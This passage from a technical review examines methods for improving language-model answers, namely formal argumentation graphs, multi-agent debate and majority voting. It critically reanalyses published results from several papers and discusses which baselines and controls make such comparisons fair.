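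Walton's schemes can help a model ask more specific questions. In Zhou, Saadat-Yazdi and Kökciyan's *DayDreamer at CQs-Gen 2025*, the model first fills in the template of the matching scheme, which for expert opinion would mean naming the expert, the field and the claim. It then generates the questions that go with that scheme and picks the three most useful. However, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, collected about 5,000 human-annotated questions and found that writing good ones was difficult for the 11 models they tested. They intended the questions mainly to help people think critically about a text, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether a model improves its own answers by asking itself better questions.

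### A formal solver attached to a small model

Before they turned to critical questions, the same three researchers had tried Dung's method directly. The pipeline in Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons's *Can formal argumentative reasoning enhance LLMs performances?* (2024) works as follows:

1. The model writes three short answers to the user's question, with three supporting arguments for each.
2. The model compares all these arguments and lists the conflicts between them.
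3. A separate program, a solver called ASPARTIX, computes the grounded extension, or a preferred one if the grounded extension is empty.
4. The model answers the user's question with a summary of the surviving arguments in its prompt.

The researchers tested a compressed version of Mistral 7B on all 160 MT-Bench questions, which span eight categories. GPT-4 scored the answers, and the researchers checked its scores. The average score rose from 5.96 to 6.09 out of 10.

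The largest gain was 0.35 points, in the humanities. Mathematics stayed at 2.80, partly because the program split formulas into pieces and treated each one as a separate argument. Writing and role-play got slightly worse, and the researchers suspect that combining a summary of arguments with an instruction to reason step by step made the model less creative. The arguments sometimes covered only the first half of a two-part question, and then the final answer did too.

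Castagna and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, and it shows that the parts can be connected. It gives little reason to think that the formal step helps. The baseline was the ordinary model, which was not given three draft answers first, so the drafts may have produced the improvement without the solver. The researchers also say that the output relies heavily on the quality of the arguments the model generates.

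### Arguments with strengths

Dung's rules treat every attack as decisive, so a vague doubt defeats a well-documented fact unless another argument attacks the doubt. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for deciding whether a claim is true or false. It uses frameworks in which arguments can support as well as attack, and each argument has a strength between 0 and 1.

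The model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it. It rates how compelling and accurate each argument is, from 0 to 100 percent, in a separate call. In the two-layer version, it also writes and rates one argument for and one against each of the first two, which makes seven arguments including the claim. The claim also needs a starting score, which is either a neutral 0.5 or the model's own estimate of how likely the claim is to be true.

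A formula called DF-QuAD then computes the final strength. It first combines all the attackers of an argument into one number and all its supporters into another:

a = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × …

s = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the strengths of the attackers, and s₁, s₂ and so on are those of the supporters. If there are none, the number is 0. With starting score v, the final strength is

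v + (1 − v) × (s − a) if the supporters are at least as strong,

v − v × (a − s) if the attackers are stronger.

The difference between the two sides therefore moves the score part of the way towards 1 or 0. The method classifies the claim as true if the resulting score is above 0.5.

One of the paper's examples evaluates the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument, that his works were controversial, has a strength of 0.85. The attacking argument, that precise historical records are lacking, has a strength of 0.70. The claim starts at a neutral 0.5 and ends at 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.70) = 0.575, so it is judged true.

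In the two-layer version, the program works from the outermost arguments inwards. Suppose someone objects to the attacking argument by pointing out that good records do exist, and this objection has a strength of 0.6. The attacking argument's strength drops from 0.70 to 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.6 = 0.28. The claim's strength then rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.28) = 0.785.

The paper reports a final strength of 0.75 for the Kepler claim, not 0.575. With those two arguments, the formula gives 0.75 only if the claim starts at about 0.71. So the model would already have scored the claim as true before the arguments were applied, and they would have raised the score by only about 0.04.

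### How much the arguments add

Freedman and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 500 claims, half true and half false. They adapted TruthfulClaim from TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, StrategyClaim from questions that take several steps of reasoning, and MedClaim from medical board examinations. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the seven models they used on all three sets. These models ranged from Mistral 7B to GPT-4o mini.

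| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72.4 | 66.4 | 60.4 |
| Model's own confidence in the claim | 72.4 | 65.4 | 59.1 |
| Chain of thought | 74.3 | 67.7 | 62.3 |
| Arguments, neutral start, one layer | 66.6 | 59.6 | 55.1 |
| Arguments, neutral start, two layers | 67.4 | 61.4 | 55.9 |
| Arguments, estimated start, one layer | 73.6 | 66.1 | 58.1 |
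| Arguments, estimated start, two layers | 72.9 | 65.3 | 58.0 |

The paper claims that its method performs on par with chain-of-thought prompting and makes verdicts easier to explain and contest. For the versions with an estimated start, the claim of parity is fair on the first two sets but generous on MedClaim, where they trail by about four points. The versions with a neutral start trail by about six to eight points on every set, and on MedClaim they beat guessing by only five or six points. GPT-4o, which the researchers tried only on MedClaim, scored 85 percent with a direct question or a chain of thought, at most 83 with an estimated start and at most 76 with a neutral one.

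The second row of the table is the most useful comparison because its prompt, which asks for the model's confidence, is nearly identical to the one that sets the estimated start. The difference between that row and the last two therefore measures what the arguments contribute. Averaged over the 21 combinations of model and dataset, one layer of arguments raises accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points and two layers lower it by the same amount, so almost all of the accuracy comes from the model's initial estimate.

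This follows partly from the formula. If the model starts at 0.8, the attackers must be at least 0.375 stronger than the supporters to reverse the verdict, since 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5. From a neutral start any difference is enough, and with one layer the verdict depends only on which of the two arguments got the higher rating.

The ratings also depend on the wording of the prompts. In a pilot with the open model Mixtral on TruthfulClaim, using one layer of arguments and a neutral start, accuracy ranged from 56 to 77 percent depending on the prompts for writing and rating the arguments. Freedman and colleagues also tried several prompts for the baselines and chose those with the best average, so the comparison in the table is reasonably even in that respect. It is less even in the number of model calls. A chain of thought takes two calls in their setup, while two layers of arguments with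 an estimated start take 13, because each of the six arguments needs one call to write and one to rate, and rating the claim takes one more.

### Explaining and contesting a verdict

The case for the method is therefore that people can check its result. An argument graph's verdict is calculated from the arguments and their scores, so anyone with the graph can repeat the arithmetic and get the same verdict. A written chain of thought, by contrast, may not be the reason for the model's answer, because nothing forces the answer to follow from the steps.

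A user can also change the graph. In one example from StrategyClaim, the method had classified a true claim as false. The attacking argument had a strength of 0.9 but contained a fallacy. When the researchers lowered its strength to 0.5, the verdict changed to true. By contrast, a user who tells a chatbot that its reasoning is fallacious can't be sure what its next answer will be.

Freedman and colleagues prove two properties of the formula. Raising the score of an argument on the claim's side never lowers the claim's final strength, and neither does adding a new argument on that side. Likewise, raising the score of an opposing argument or adding a new one never raises the claim's strength. An argument that attacks an attacker counts as on the claim's side. These properties guarantee only the direction of a change, which may be too small to alter the verdict. They also hold whether or not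 the user is right, so a mistaken user can push a correct verdict towards a wrong one just as reliably.

The explanation is complete only for the last step. It shows how 0.85 and 0.70 become 0.575, but not why the model rated the first argument at 0.85. When the starting score is estimated, an unexplained number usually determines the verdict, and this is the version that matches chain-of-thought prompting. Making the verdict depend on the visible arguments requires the neutral start, which is less accurate.

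Freedman and colleagues had not yet tested whether people find the graphs useful. *ArgLLM-App* (2026) provides an interface that would make such a test easier. It displays the graph for a claim, such as "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030", and lets the user add arguments at any point.

### Graphs from several model instances

Multi-agent debate also produces arguments for and against an answer, but they stay in a transcript, and a vote or a judge decides. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARGORA*, turn such a discussion into graphs:

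1. Three instances of a model, called experts, each give an answer to the question, and these answers become the main arguments.
2. The experts write further arguments that support or attack the main arguments or one another.
3. Another instance, called the orchestrator, gives every argument a starting score.
4. A formula, by default DF-QuAD, computes the final strength of each main argument, and the strongest one wins.

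Repetition becomes a problem when there are many arguments. Under DF-QuAD, two attackers with a strength of 0.5 each count together as 0.75 and three as 0.875, even if all three make the same point in different words. ARGORA therefore measures how similar a new argument is to those already in the graph and leaves out near-duplicates.

The program can also measure how much an argument mattered by removing its link to the argument it supports or attacks and recomputing the result. In the Kepler example with a neutral start, the claim has a strength of 0.575. Without the attacking argument it would be 0.925, and without the supporting argument 0.15. The supporting argument therefore raises the strength by 0.425 and the attacking argument lowers it by 0.35, so the supporting argument has slightly more influence. Jin and colleagues describe this as causal attribution, which is accurate within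 the graph, but the method does not identify what caused the model to write an argument or the orchestrator to give it a high score.

Finally, the orchestrator reads a condensed transcript without seeing the strengths and gives its own confidence in each answer. If it prefers a different answer with enough confidence, and removing one link would make that answer win, the program may switch to it.

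The main experiments used GPT-4o mini throughout. The four baselines were a direct answer, an answer with a reasoning prompt like the one the experts received, and two majority votes, each over three answers of one kind. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the "best baseline" column shows the highest baseline score for each task. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and the MuSR tasks require reasoning about long stories.

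| Task | Questions | Direct answer | Best baseline | ARGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 500 | 60.4 | 61.8 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 500 | 79.6 | 82.2 | 81.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 500 | 79.2 | 82.6 | 88.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 39.4 | 45.9 | 45.5 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 250 | 61.2 | 63.2 | 66.4 |
| MuSR, object placement | 256 | 52.3 | 52.3 | 52.3 |
| MuSR, team allocation | 250 | 53.6 | 54.8 | 56.4 |

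ARGORA beat every baseline on four of the seven tasks. Its lead on TruthfulQA stands out, at 28 more correct answers than the best baseline. Its leads of eight answers on murder mysteries and four on team allocation could easily be chance. The last step hardly mattered, changing the number of correct answers by one or two on three tasks and not at all on the others.

The majority vote was a weak baseline because the researchers set the temperature to zero in all experiments, and voting can only help when the samples differ. The samples evidently still varied somewhat, because voting over direct answers lowered the TruthfulQA score from 79.2 to 75.8 percent, but a normal test of majority vote would sample at a higher temperature. Jin and colleagues call the vote compute-matched because it uses three samples and ARGORA has three experts. But ARGORA uses more compute, because its experts also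 write further arguments and the orchestrator scores them all.

A better test of the graph compares the main argument with the highest starting score in ARGORA, before the formula runs, with the one that has the highest final strength afterwards. When the experts disagreed, switching from the first to the second corrected more errors than it introduced on six of the seven tasks, all except object placement. This comparison leaves out the benefit of having several experts, so it is evidence that the supporting and attacking arguments contain useful information. On team allocation, however, the strongest wrong answer had a higher final strength on average than the strongest correct one.

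Jin and colleagues also tested ARGORA on a fabricated report of a ransomware attack containing four deliberate inconsistencies, this time running it on three instances of Qwen3-14B. ARGORA identified the report as fabricated and found all four inconsistencies, while a single instance of the same model and two larger models accepted the report as genuine. This is weak evidence because it is only one example, and there was no genuine report to check whether the three instances would have flagged that too.

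### The same model on both sides

In most of these systems, a single model either writes the plan and answers the questions about it, or writes the arguments, finds the conflicts and sets the strengths. A model that has learned the misconception that people use only a tenth of their brains might write a persuasive argument for the claim and rate it 0.9, then write a weak objection and rate it 0.4. From a neutral start, the claim's score rises to 0.75, so the verdict is wrong even though the arithmetic is correct and anyone can check it.

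*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) argues that more self-questioning may not help because a model's chain of thought, self-evaluation and repeated samples all come from closely related probability distributions, which favour the same familiar continuations. Agreement among them may therefore reflect what is common in the training text rather than what is true. The paper proposes a format for recording claims, evidence and objections but reports no experiments, so it leaves this explanation untested. The explanation fits Freedman and colleagues' results, in which the model's arguments rarely improved on its first impression. ARGORA's gain on the misconceptions in TruthfulQA is evidence against it, since the experts, the orchestrator and the baselines all used the same model.

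Most of the information enters the formula through the strengths. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, kept Freedman and colleagues' graphs and formula but compared two approaches to setting the strengths, using either the model's own ratings or one of three more elaborate methods that sample ten versions of an argument and measure how far they agree in meaning. Across three models, three datasets and four versions of the graph, the model's own ratings were best or tied for best in 25 of 36 cases, and never significantly worse than the best.

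With a neutral start, one of the sampling methods, Eccentricity, scored between 45 and 55 percent in every case, about the same as guessing. The models' own ratings scored between 57 and 76 percent. Both used the same formula, so its transparency did not make up for poor estimates of argument strength. The sampling methods may do badly because they measure consistency, and there can be many different good arguments for a true claim. Zhou and colleagues also had to convert the sampling methods' scores to a range from 0 to 1, which they acknowledge probably hurt those methods' performance.

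When the claim started from the model's own estimate, poor argument strengths lowered accuracy much less. On TruthfulClaim with one layer, Gemma 2 scored 50.4 percent with Eccentricity from a neutral start and 71.4 percent from its own estimate, close to the 73.2 percent it reached with its own ratings. A graph with nearly worthless argument strengths can therefore score almost as well as a good one, and a user who read its arguments as the explanation for its verdicts would be misled.

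One remedy is to have a different model set the strengths. In Ng, Jiang and colleagues' *MArgE* (2025), three small open models each write a tree of arguments about a claim. A program merges the trees and can combine similar arguments, then GPT-4o mini rates each argument for relevance, factuality and ambiguity. In one example, it gave two obviously invented arguments a strength of 0.05, so they had almost no influence. Ng and colleagues report significantly higher accuracy than GPT-4o mini alone, a vote over argument graphs from the separate models, and unstructured debate. Models trained on similar text can still share a misconception, but the rating model can catch errors that the writing models miss. The ratings are a form of external feedback, so the results give little evidence about what a model can achieve by arguing with itself.

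The arguments can also come from outside the model. Jin and colleagues mention ArgRAG, which builds its graphs from retrieved evidence, and *ArgLLM-App* can work from a user's own document. A retrieved page about brain scans could supply the objection that the model failed to write, unless the model that rates the objection rates it too low.

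## Debate between copies of a model

Standard multi-agent debate has no formula like ARGORA's, so an argument affects the result only if it leads a copy of the model to change its answer before the final vote.

### The procedure

Most later work follows the design in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, which reported gains over a single model on arithmetic, factual questions and biographies. Each copy of the frozen model, called an agent, has its own conversation:

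1. Every agent answers the question independently.
2. The program shows each agent the other agents' answers and reasoning, and asks it to keep or revise its own answer.
3. The program repeats step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, always using the answers from the round before.
4. The most frequent final answer wins.

If x is the question and y(i, t) is agent i's answer after t exchanges, then

y(i, t) = M(x, y(1, t − 1), …, y(N, t − 1)),

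where M is the model and N the number of agents. With T exchanges the agents write N × (T + 1) answers in all.

Suppose three agents work out the price of three £12 tickets with £5 off the whole order. Two answer £31. The other takes £5 off each ticket and answers £21, then corrects itself after reading the other solutions. A majority vote on the first answers would also have given £31, so the debate didn't change the result. It would have done so if two agents had started with £21 and the agent with £31 had persuaded at least one of them.

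A debate therefore combines two things, having several answers and exchanging arguments about them. A comparison with one agent measures both together.

### Voting without the discussion

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) measured the effects of voting and debate separately by taking a vote before the agents had read each other's answers. They tested five agents on seven benchmarks with checkable answers, covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, everyday knowledge, choosing a plausible continuation of a text, and predicting which reply people preferred. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

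| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Vote over five first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, all agents read all answers, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| The same, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Debate, agents read only some answers, two rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Debate through a central agent, two rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |

Voting did better than debate even though it used only five answers, while debate used 15 across the first answers and two rounds of discussion.

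Much of voting's lead on Qwen comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99 percent and the two-round debate scored 76. Without arithmetic, the averages are 73.2 percent for voting and 73.4 for debate. On Llama, voting stays ahead without arithmetic, by 69.7 percent to 67.2. The results are therefore better evidence that discussion adds little on most of these tasks than that voting is generally better.

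Predicting people's preferences is the only one of the seven tasks that involves values, and debate did slightly better there. Llama scored 54.0 percent with one version of debate and 49.7 percent with a vote, and Qwen's best debate beat the vote by two points. All these scores are close to the 50 percent expected from guessing between two replies, so they are weak evidence about whether discussion helps a model judge what people value.

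Choi and colleagues also tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on school mathematics and text continuation, where voting and the best debates scored within half a point of each other. When the agents had different roles, such as doctor and programmer, voting scored 93.7 percent on school mathematics against 89.0 for the best debate, but debate did better on medicine, with 84.2 percent against 82.4. News summaries can't be put to a simple vote, so the researchers measured how much the best agent's summary overlapped with a reference summary after each round, and the overlap barely changed.

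### Why the average agent may not improve

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model of a debate. Each agent has a weight for every possible answer and gives each answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After each round, the agent reads the answers, including its own, and adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave that answer.

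Let p be an agent's belief in the correct answer, meaning the correct answer's share of its total weight S. If c of the N answers it reads are correct, its new belief is

p′ = (S × p + c) / (S + N).

When all agents start with the same weights and read all the answers, each answer is correct with probability p, so the expected value of c is N × p. Therefore

E[p′] = (S × p + N × p) / (S + N) = p.

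A quantity like this is a martingale, which means that it may go up or down but its expected next value is its current value. For example, three agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so p is 0.6. After one exchange, their belief is 0.75 if all three first answers were right, 0.625 if two were, 0.5 if one was and 0.375 if none was. The probabilities of these outcomes are 0.216, 0.432, 0.288 and 0.064, so the expected belief is still 0.6.

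The theorem also covers agents that read only some of the others, as long as the average belief among the agents they read equals their own. The assumption that agents only count answers is more questionable. Under it, a careful proof influences other agents no more than a guess does, and an agent can't find a mistake by thinking again.

The theorem applies to individual agents, so debate can still change the accuracy of the final vote. In the example, the probability that the vote is right falls from 0.648 on the first answers to 0.642 after one exchange, because agents that have read the same answers are more likely to make the same mistake. The arithmetic results fit this pattern. One Qwen agent scored 81 percent and a vote over independent answers scored 99 percent, but after two rounds of discussion the vote's score fell to near that of a single agent.

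Choi and colleagues found that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. This does not confirm that agents only count answers, because accuracy would also stay flat if good and bad arguments persuaded them equally often. The theorem also does not explain why Qwen's arithmetic score fell to 43 percent in the two-round debate through a central agent.

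The researchers then tried to steer the debate towards correct answers. When they gave the program the right answers and had it stop agents from changing a correct answer, Qwen's average after five rounds rose from about 71 to 82.9 percent. Real users don't have the right answers, so the researchers also tried using the majority's answer instead. In one version, agents that agreed with the majority kept their answer, and the average was 75.2 percent. In the other, each agent adopted the majority's answer with a probability of 30 percent, and the average was 75.8 percent. Both versions did better than ordinary debate but worse than a simple vote, which averaged 76.9 percent.

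### Nine answers with and without discussion

Debate had more answers to work with than voting in that comparison. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) gave both methods nine answers in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*. Three agents each answered and then revised twice, and the control was a vote over nine independent samples. They tested 23 open models with 0.6 to 109 billion weights, on 100 questions per task and 40 biographies of computer scientists. The scores below are percentages averaged over the models. For biographies, the score is the share of claims supported by a reference article, counting only claims the article supports or contradicts.

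| Task | One agent | Debate | Nine samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| CSQA (everyday knowledge) | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Biographies | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 |

Debate beat a single agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the three question-answering tasks where the models had room to improve. It did not beat voting over nine samples. The two methods were statistically indistinguishable on arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU, and voting scored 2.3 points higher on CSQA.

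The biography result is harder to interpret. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that seeing other agents' biographies makes a biography less accurate, but the single agent also wrote without seeing any others and scored slightly lower than the debate. Most of the control's lead must therefore come from pooling nine biographies, not from their independence alone.

Debate and voting generated almost the same number of tokens, but debate used 3.4 times as many when input tokens are included, because each agent rereads the others' answers in every round. Debate also took 1.6 times as long.

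Debate can also fail because models that reason at length may, after a few rounds, reach the limit on how much text they can read at once. The agent then returns an empty answer, which the scoring program marks as wrong. In some conditions with seven agents, at least 93 percent of one model's final answers were empty. In one set of comparisons, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points before Ferreira and colleagues fixed this problem, and the difference was 0.06 points afterwards. Any study that finds debate harmful should therefore report how many answers were empty.

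### Why repaired answers don't add up to a gain

In the transcripts, discussion sometimes corrected mistakes. When most agents started with a wrong answer, teams of different models overturned it 63.7 percent of the time, and teams of identical models did so 42.9 percent of the time. Across all agents and questions, 7.6 percent of answers went from wrong to right and 4.0 percent from right to wrong. Agents therefore became more accurate on average, which the martingale theorem does not predict.

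Discussion can correct wrong answers even though it shows no gain over voting. Suppose the first majority among three agents is right on 80 of 100 questions. Discussion corrects 9 of the 20 wrong majorities but turns 4 of the right ones wrong, for a score of 85. If the program instead collects six more independent answers, the same number that discussion adds, the vote may also rise to 85. Some corrections also don't change the result of the vote, as when an outvoted agent adopts an answer that had already won.

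Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6 percent for the first answers to 87.2 percent after one exchange, then stayed about the same for up to five rounds. On CSQA, it fell after the first exchange.

Debate in mixed teams corrected more mistakes, but it did not beat voting either. Across 80 teams of three different models, debate scored 88.4 percent, and a vote over nine samples from the same models scored 89.4. Teams of weaker models sometimes beat their best member by ten points or more through debate, but voting produced even larger gains in those cases. These results favor having several small models vote without debating. For teams with four different models and five agents, however, debate and voting were statistically tied overall, and one type of team did better with debate on MMLU.

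These findings cover small open models and mostly questions with one right answer. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models because frontier models score almost perfectly on many of these benchmarks, which leaves debate little room to improve them. Larger models might make better use of arguments on harder questions, but this has not yet been tested with equal budgets.

### Predicting which questions need a debate

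Debate and voting may solve different questions even if they score the same on average, so a program that could pick the better method for each question would beat both. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) looked for a way to do this with little compute. In their debate, two agents answered, criticised each other and made closing statements before a moderator decided. They compared it with greedy decoding and a vote over three samples. Each method could generate up to 960 tokens, though debate used far more of this allowance on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts.

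Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.7 percent on MuSiQue with debate, 40.3 with a vote and 39.7 with greedy decoding. Ministral 3 8B did best with a vote, at 49.0 percent, and scored 47.0 with debate. On GSM8K, Llama scored 60.7 percent with debate and 83.3 with a vote. Ministral did best with greedy decoding, at 90.7 percent.

If a program always picked a method that got the question right, the MuSiQue scores would be about 14 points above the best single method for both models. Part of that gap would appear even if the three methods were equally suited to every question, because two of them sample at random and may get the same question wrong in one run and right in another. The real room for improvement is probably smaller than 14 points.

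Hu and colleagues used disagreement among the three samples as the signal. The table shows how many MuSiQue questions debate got right when the vote got them wrong, and how many it got wrong when the vote got them right.

| First three samples | Llama: questions | Repaired | Spoiled | Ministral: questions | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 127 | 17 | 18 | 98 | 5 | 8 |
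| Two agree | 99 | 14 | 17 | 109 | 8 | 16 |
| All different | 74 | 16 | 2 | 93 | 14 | 9 |

Debate helped on balance only when all three answers differed. A rule that starts a debate only in those cases scored 1.3 points above the best single method for Llama and 1.7 points above it for Ministral, though neither gain is statistically significant. Debate corrected Llama's answers to 47 questions, but on 31 of them at least two of the three answers agreed, so the rule would not have started a debate. The paper's abstract says all three answers agreed on these 31 questions, but they did so on only 17.

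Hu and colleagues conclude that disagreement predicts where debate is safe but not where it is useful. Yet the vote was seldom right when all three answers differed, so there were few correct answers for debate to overturn. For Ministral, the vote was right on about 18 of those 93 questions, and debate made half of those answers wrong. Drawing a few more samples would be a simpler way to break a three-way tie and a good control for the rule.

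They also asked Llama to give one reason why its unanimous answer might be wrong, then keep or change that answer. It changed all 127 answers, including 66 that were right. The prompt may have pushed it to do so by asking only for a reason against the answer.

*iMAD* (Fan, Yoon and Ji, 2026) draws on more signals. A model writes an answer, an objection to it and its confidence in each. A small trained classifier then uses 41 features of the text, such as hedging words, to decide whether to start a debate. Across six sets of questions, three with images, debating every question corrected 4.9 to 19.1 percent of answers and turned 3.4 to 14.0 percent from right to wrong. This took roughly four to six times as many tokens as a single chain of thought.

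Fan and colleagues report up to 92 percent fewer tokens and accuracy gains of up to 13.5 percent across comparisons with several rival methods on several datasets. The language model is not trained, but the classifier is, using examples labeled only by whether the first answer was right. It therefore learns about errors in general, including those that a debate could not fix.

### More varied answers and stated confidence

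The martingale result depends on how the agents start and how they count answers, so researchers have tried to change both. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sample ten answers and start the debate with five that include as many different ones as possible. This needs no training and makes a correct answer more likely to be present at the start, but it can also weaken a correct majority. If the correct answer is 18, and seven of the ten samples are 18, two are 26 and one is 14, the chosen five might include 18 only twice.

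The paper's proof that variety helps assumes that a debate with more distinct answers is never less likely to succeed. This would often be false if agents decided only by counting answers, because adding wrong answers would pull them away from a right one. The experiments are therefore more informative than the proof. The table gives average accuracy in percent over six benchmarks, calculated from the published scores. The benchmarks cover school mathematics, everyday knowledge, plausible continuations, academic knowledge and two sets of science questions.

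| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Vote | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Debate with varied first answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Debate with both | 76.0 | 70.8 |

Varied first answers improved debate by 4.6 points on Qwen and 2.8 on Llama. This suggests that agents respond to the content of answers and don't just follow the majority. Debate's lead over voting is about one point or less and varies between tasks. On the full MMLU benchmark, voting scored more than two points higher with both models. Debate also uses more answers. Five agents that choose from ten candidates and then revise four times need 30 answers, while the vote uses five.

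Ferreira and colleagues found no benefit from diversity, but they varied the agents' personas, using ones such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles. Three nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.2 to 7.3 points on GSM8K, MMLU and CSQA, and making the personas more different recovered part of the loss. More varied personas did not make the agents' first answers disagree more, so the result is evidence against assigning personas but leaves open whether a wider choice of answers would help. In ordinary debates, Zhu and colleagues found that variety among first answers correlated only weakly with the benefit of discussion (0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama).

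Each agent gives its answer a confidence score from 0 to 10, and in the mathematical model a more confident answer adds more weight. In the earlier example with three agents and a belief of 0.6, suppose right answers add a weight of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.5. The expected belief after one exchange then rises to about 0.63, because right answers count for more. A belief that tends to rise in this way is called a submartingale. The theorem requires confidence to be higher, on average, for right answers than for wrong ones.

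Frozen models often don't meet this condition. Fan and colleagues found that wrong answers often came with high confidence scores, sometimes higher than those of right answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to train agents to report confidence accurately and to use the scores they read, so their agents are not frozen. Training explains part of the gain. Another version was trained to pick the best answer but got no reward for accurate confidence. It averaged 74.0 percent on Qwen and 70.0 percent on Llama when it started from varied answers. The comparison also leaves out a vote among the trained agents' first answers, which would show how much their discussion adds.

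### Voting or agreement

Agents can also end a debate by agreeing. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) compared four voting rules with three consensus rules, using three agents with different expert personas. In simple voting, each agent has one vote. In ranked voting, agents put the answers in order, and in cumulative voting, they divide points among the answers. Approval voting lets agents support any number of answers, and it often failed because agents supported nearly all of them. On MMLU, 59 percent of debates with approval voting reached the five-round limit.

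Under a consensus rule, the agents speak in turn and say whether they agree with the last proposal. Depending on the rule, the debate ends when more than half, more than 66 percent, or all of them agree. With three agents, the first two rules both seem to require two to agree, and debates under them ended after almost the same number of rounds. Scores under these two rules still differed by 3.5 points on one task, which gives an idea of how much chance affects the comparisons.

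The table gives Llama 3's average scores without approval voting. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for SQuAD 2.0, where the score measures how many words an answer shares with the reference answer.

| Task | 8B: one agent | 8B: voting | 8B: consensus | 70B: one agent | 70B: voting | 70B: consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 | 75.5 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
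| MMLU-Pro | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 | 60.8 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 | 45.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 | 68.0 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (several steps) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 78.2 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 | 66.8 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge tasks, the first three in the table, and voting for reasoning tasks. They report that voting beat consensus by 13.2 points on reasoning tasks with the small model. Two-thirds of that advantage comes from the murder mysteries, where the small model failed to follow the prompt both alone and under consensus. With the large model, voting was slightly worse than consensus on that task, and both were worse than one agent. Voting's advantage on SQuAD 2.0 held for both model sizes. It did better than consensus when the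 text contained the answer and worse when it didn't, so the right rule may depend on how often the correct response is that the question can't be answered.

The rules also changed the length of the debate. Agents had to talk for three rounds before voting, while consensus took 1.42 rounds on average. In a separate test on StrategyQA, adding agents slightly raised accuracy, and adding rounds before a vote slightly lowered it. The extra discussion could therefore explain some of the difference between voting and consensus.

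In the default setup, one agent wrote the first answer and the others responded to it, often by agreeing. Letting all the agents write first drafts independently, as in the standard debate procedure, raised accuracy on StrategyQA by 3.3 points. With that change, and with agents seeing only one another's solutions from the previous round, accuracy rose by 7.4 points. Both changes make the procedure more like independent sampling, but the comparisons don't include a vote among agents that never read each other's answers.

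## What the methods are compared against

A debate may beat a single agent because of its arguments or only because it produces more answers. Critique and revision has the same problem, since it gives the model a stated goal, another attempt and a criticism, and uses several times as many tokens. Any of these changes could explain a better answer. A control is a baseline that shares some of the changes, so any remaining difference has fewer possible causes.

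### Five controls, from weakest to strongest

Suppose a shop wants its chatbot to stop blaming customers for faulty goods, and a critique-and-revision loop improves its replies. The shop could compare the loop with any of the following.

| Control | What the shop would run | What a win for the loop rules out |
|---|---|---|
| One plain answer | The chatbot as it was | The replies were already as good |
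| A prompt that states the goal | "Don't blame the customer" in the system prompt | Stating the rule was enough |
| Revision without critique | "Rewrite this reply so that it doesn't blame the customer" | A second pass was enough |
| Several samples at equal cost | As many replies as the loop's tokens would pay for, and a vote or scorer to choose one | More attempts would have done as well |
| A trained model | The chatbot after training on good replies | Training would have worked better |

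The order is a rule of thumb, since a poorly trained model can be easier to beat than a good vote. The second control, a bare instruction, is hard to beat on value-laden tasks. On multiple-choice questions about bias, telling the model to be fair produced all of the improvement that moral self-correction achieved. The third control, revision without critiques, worked about as well as revision with them for the large models in Constitutional AI.

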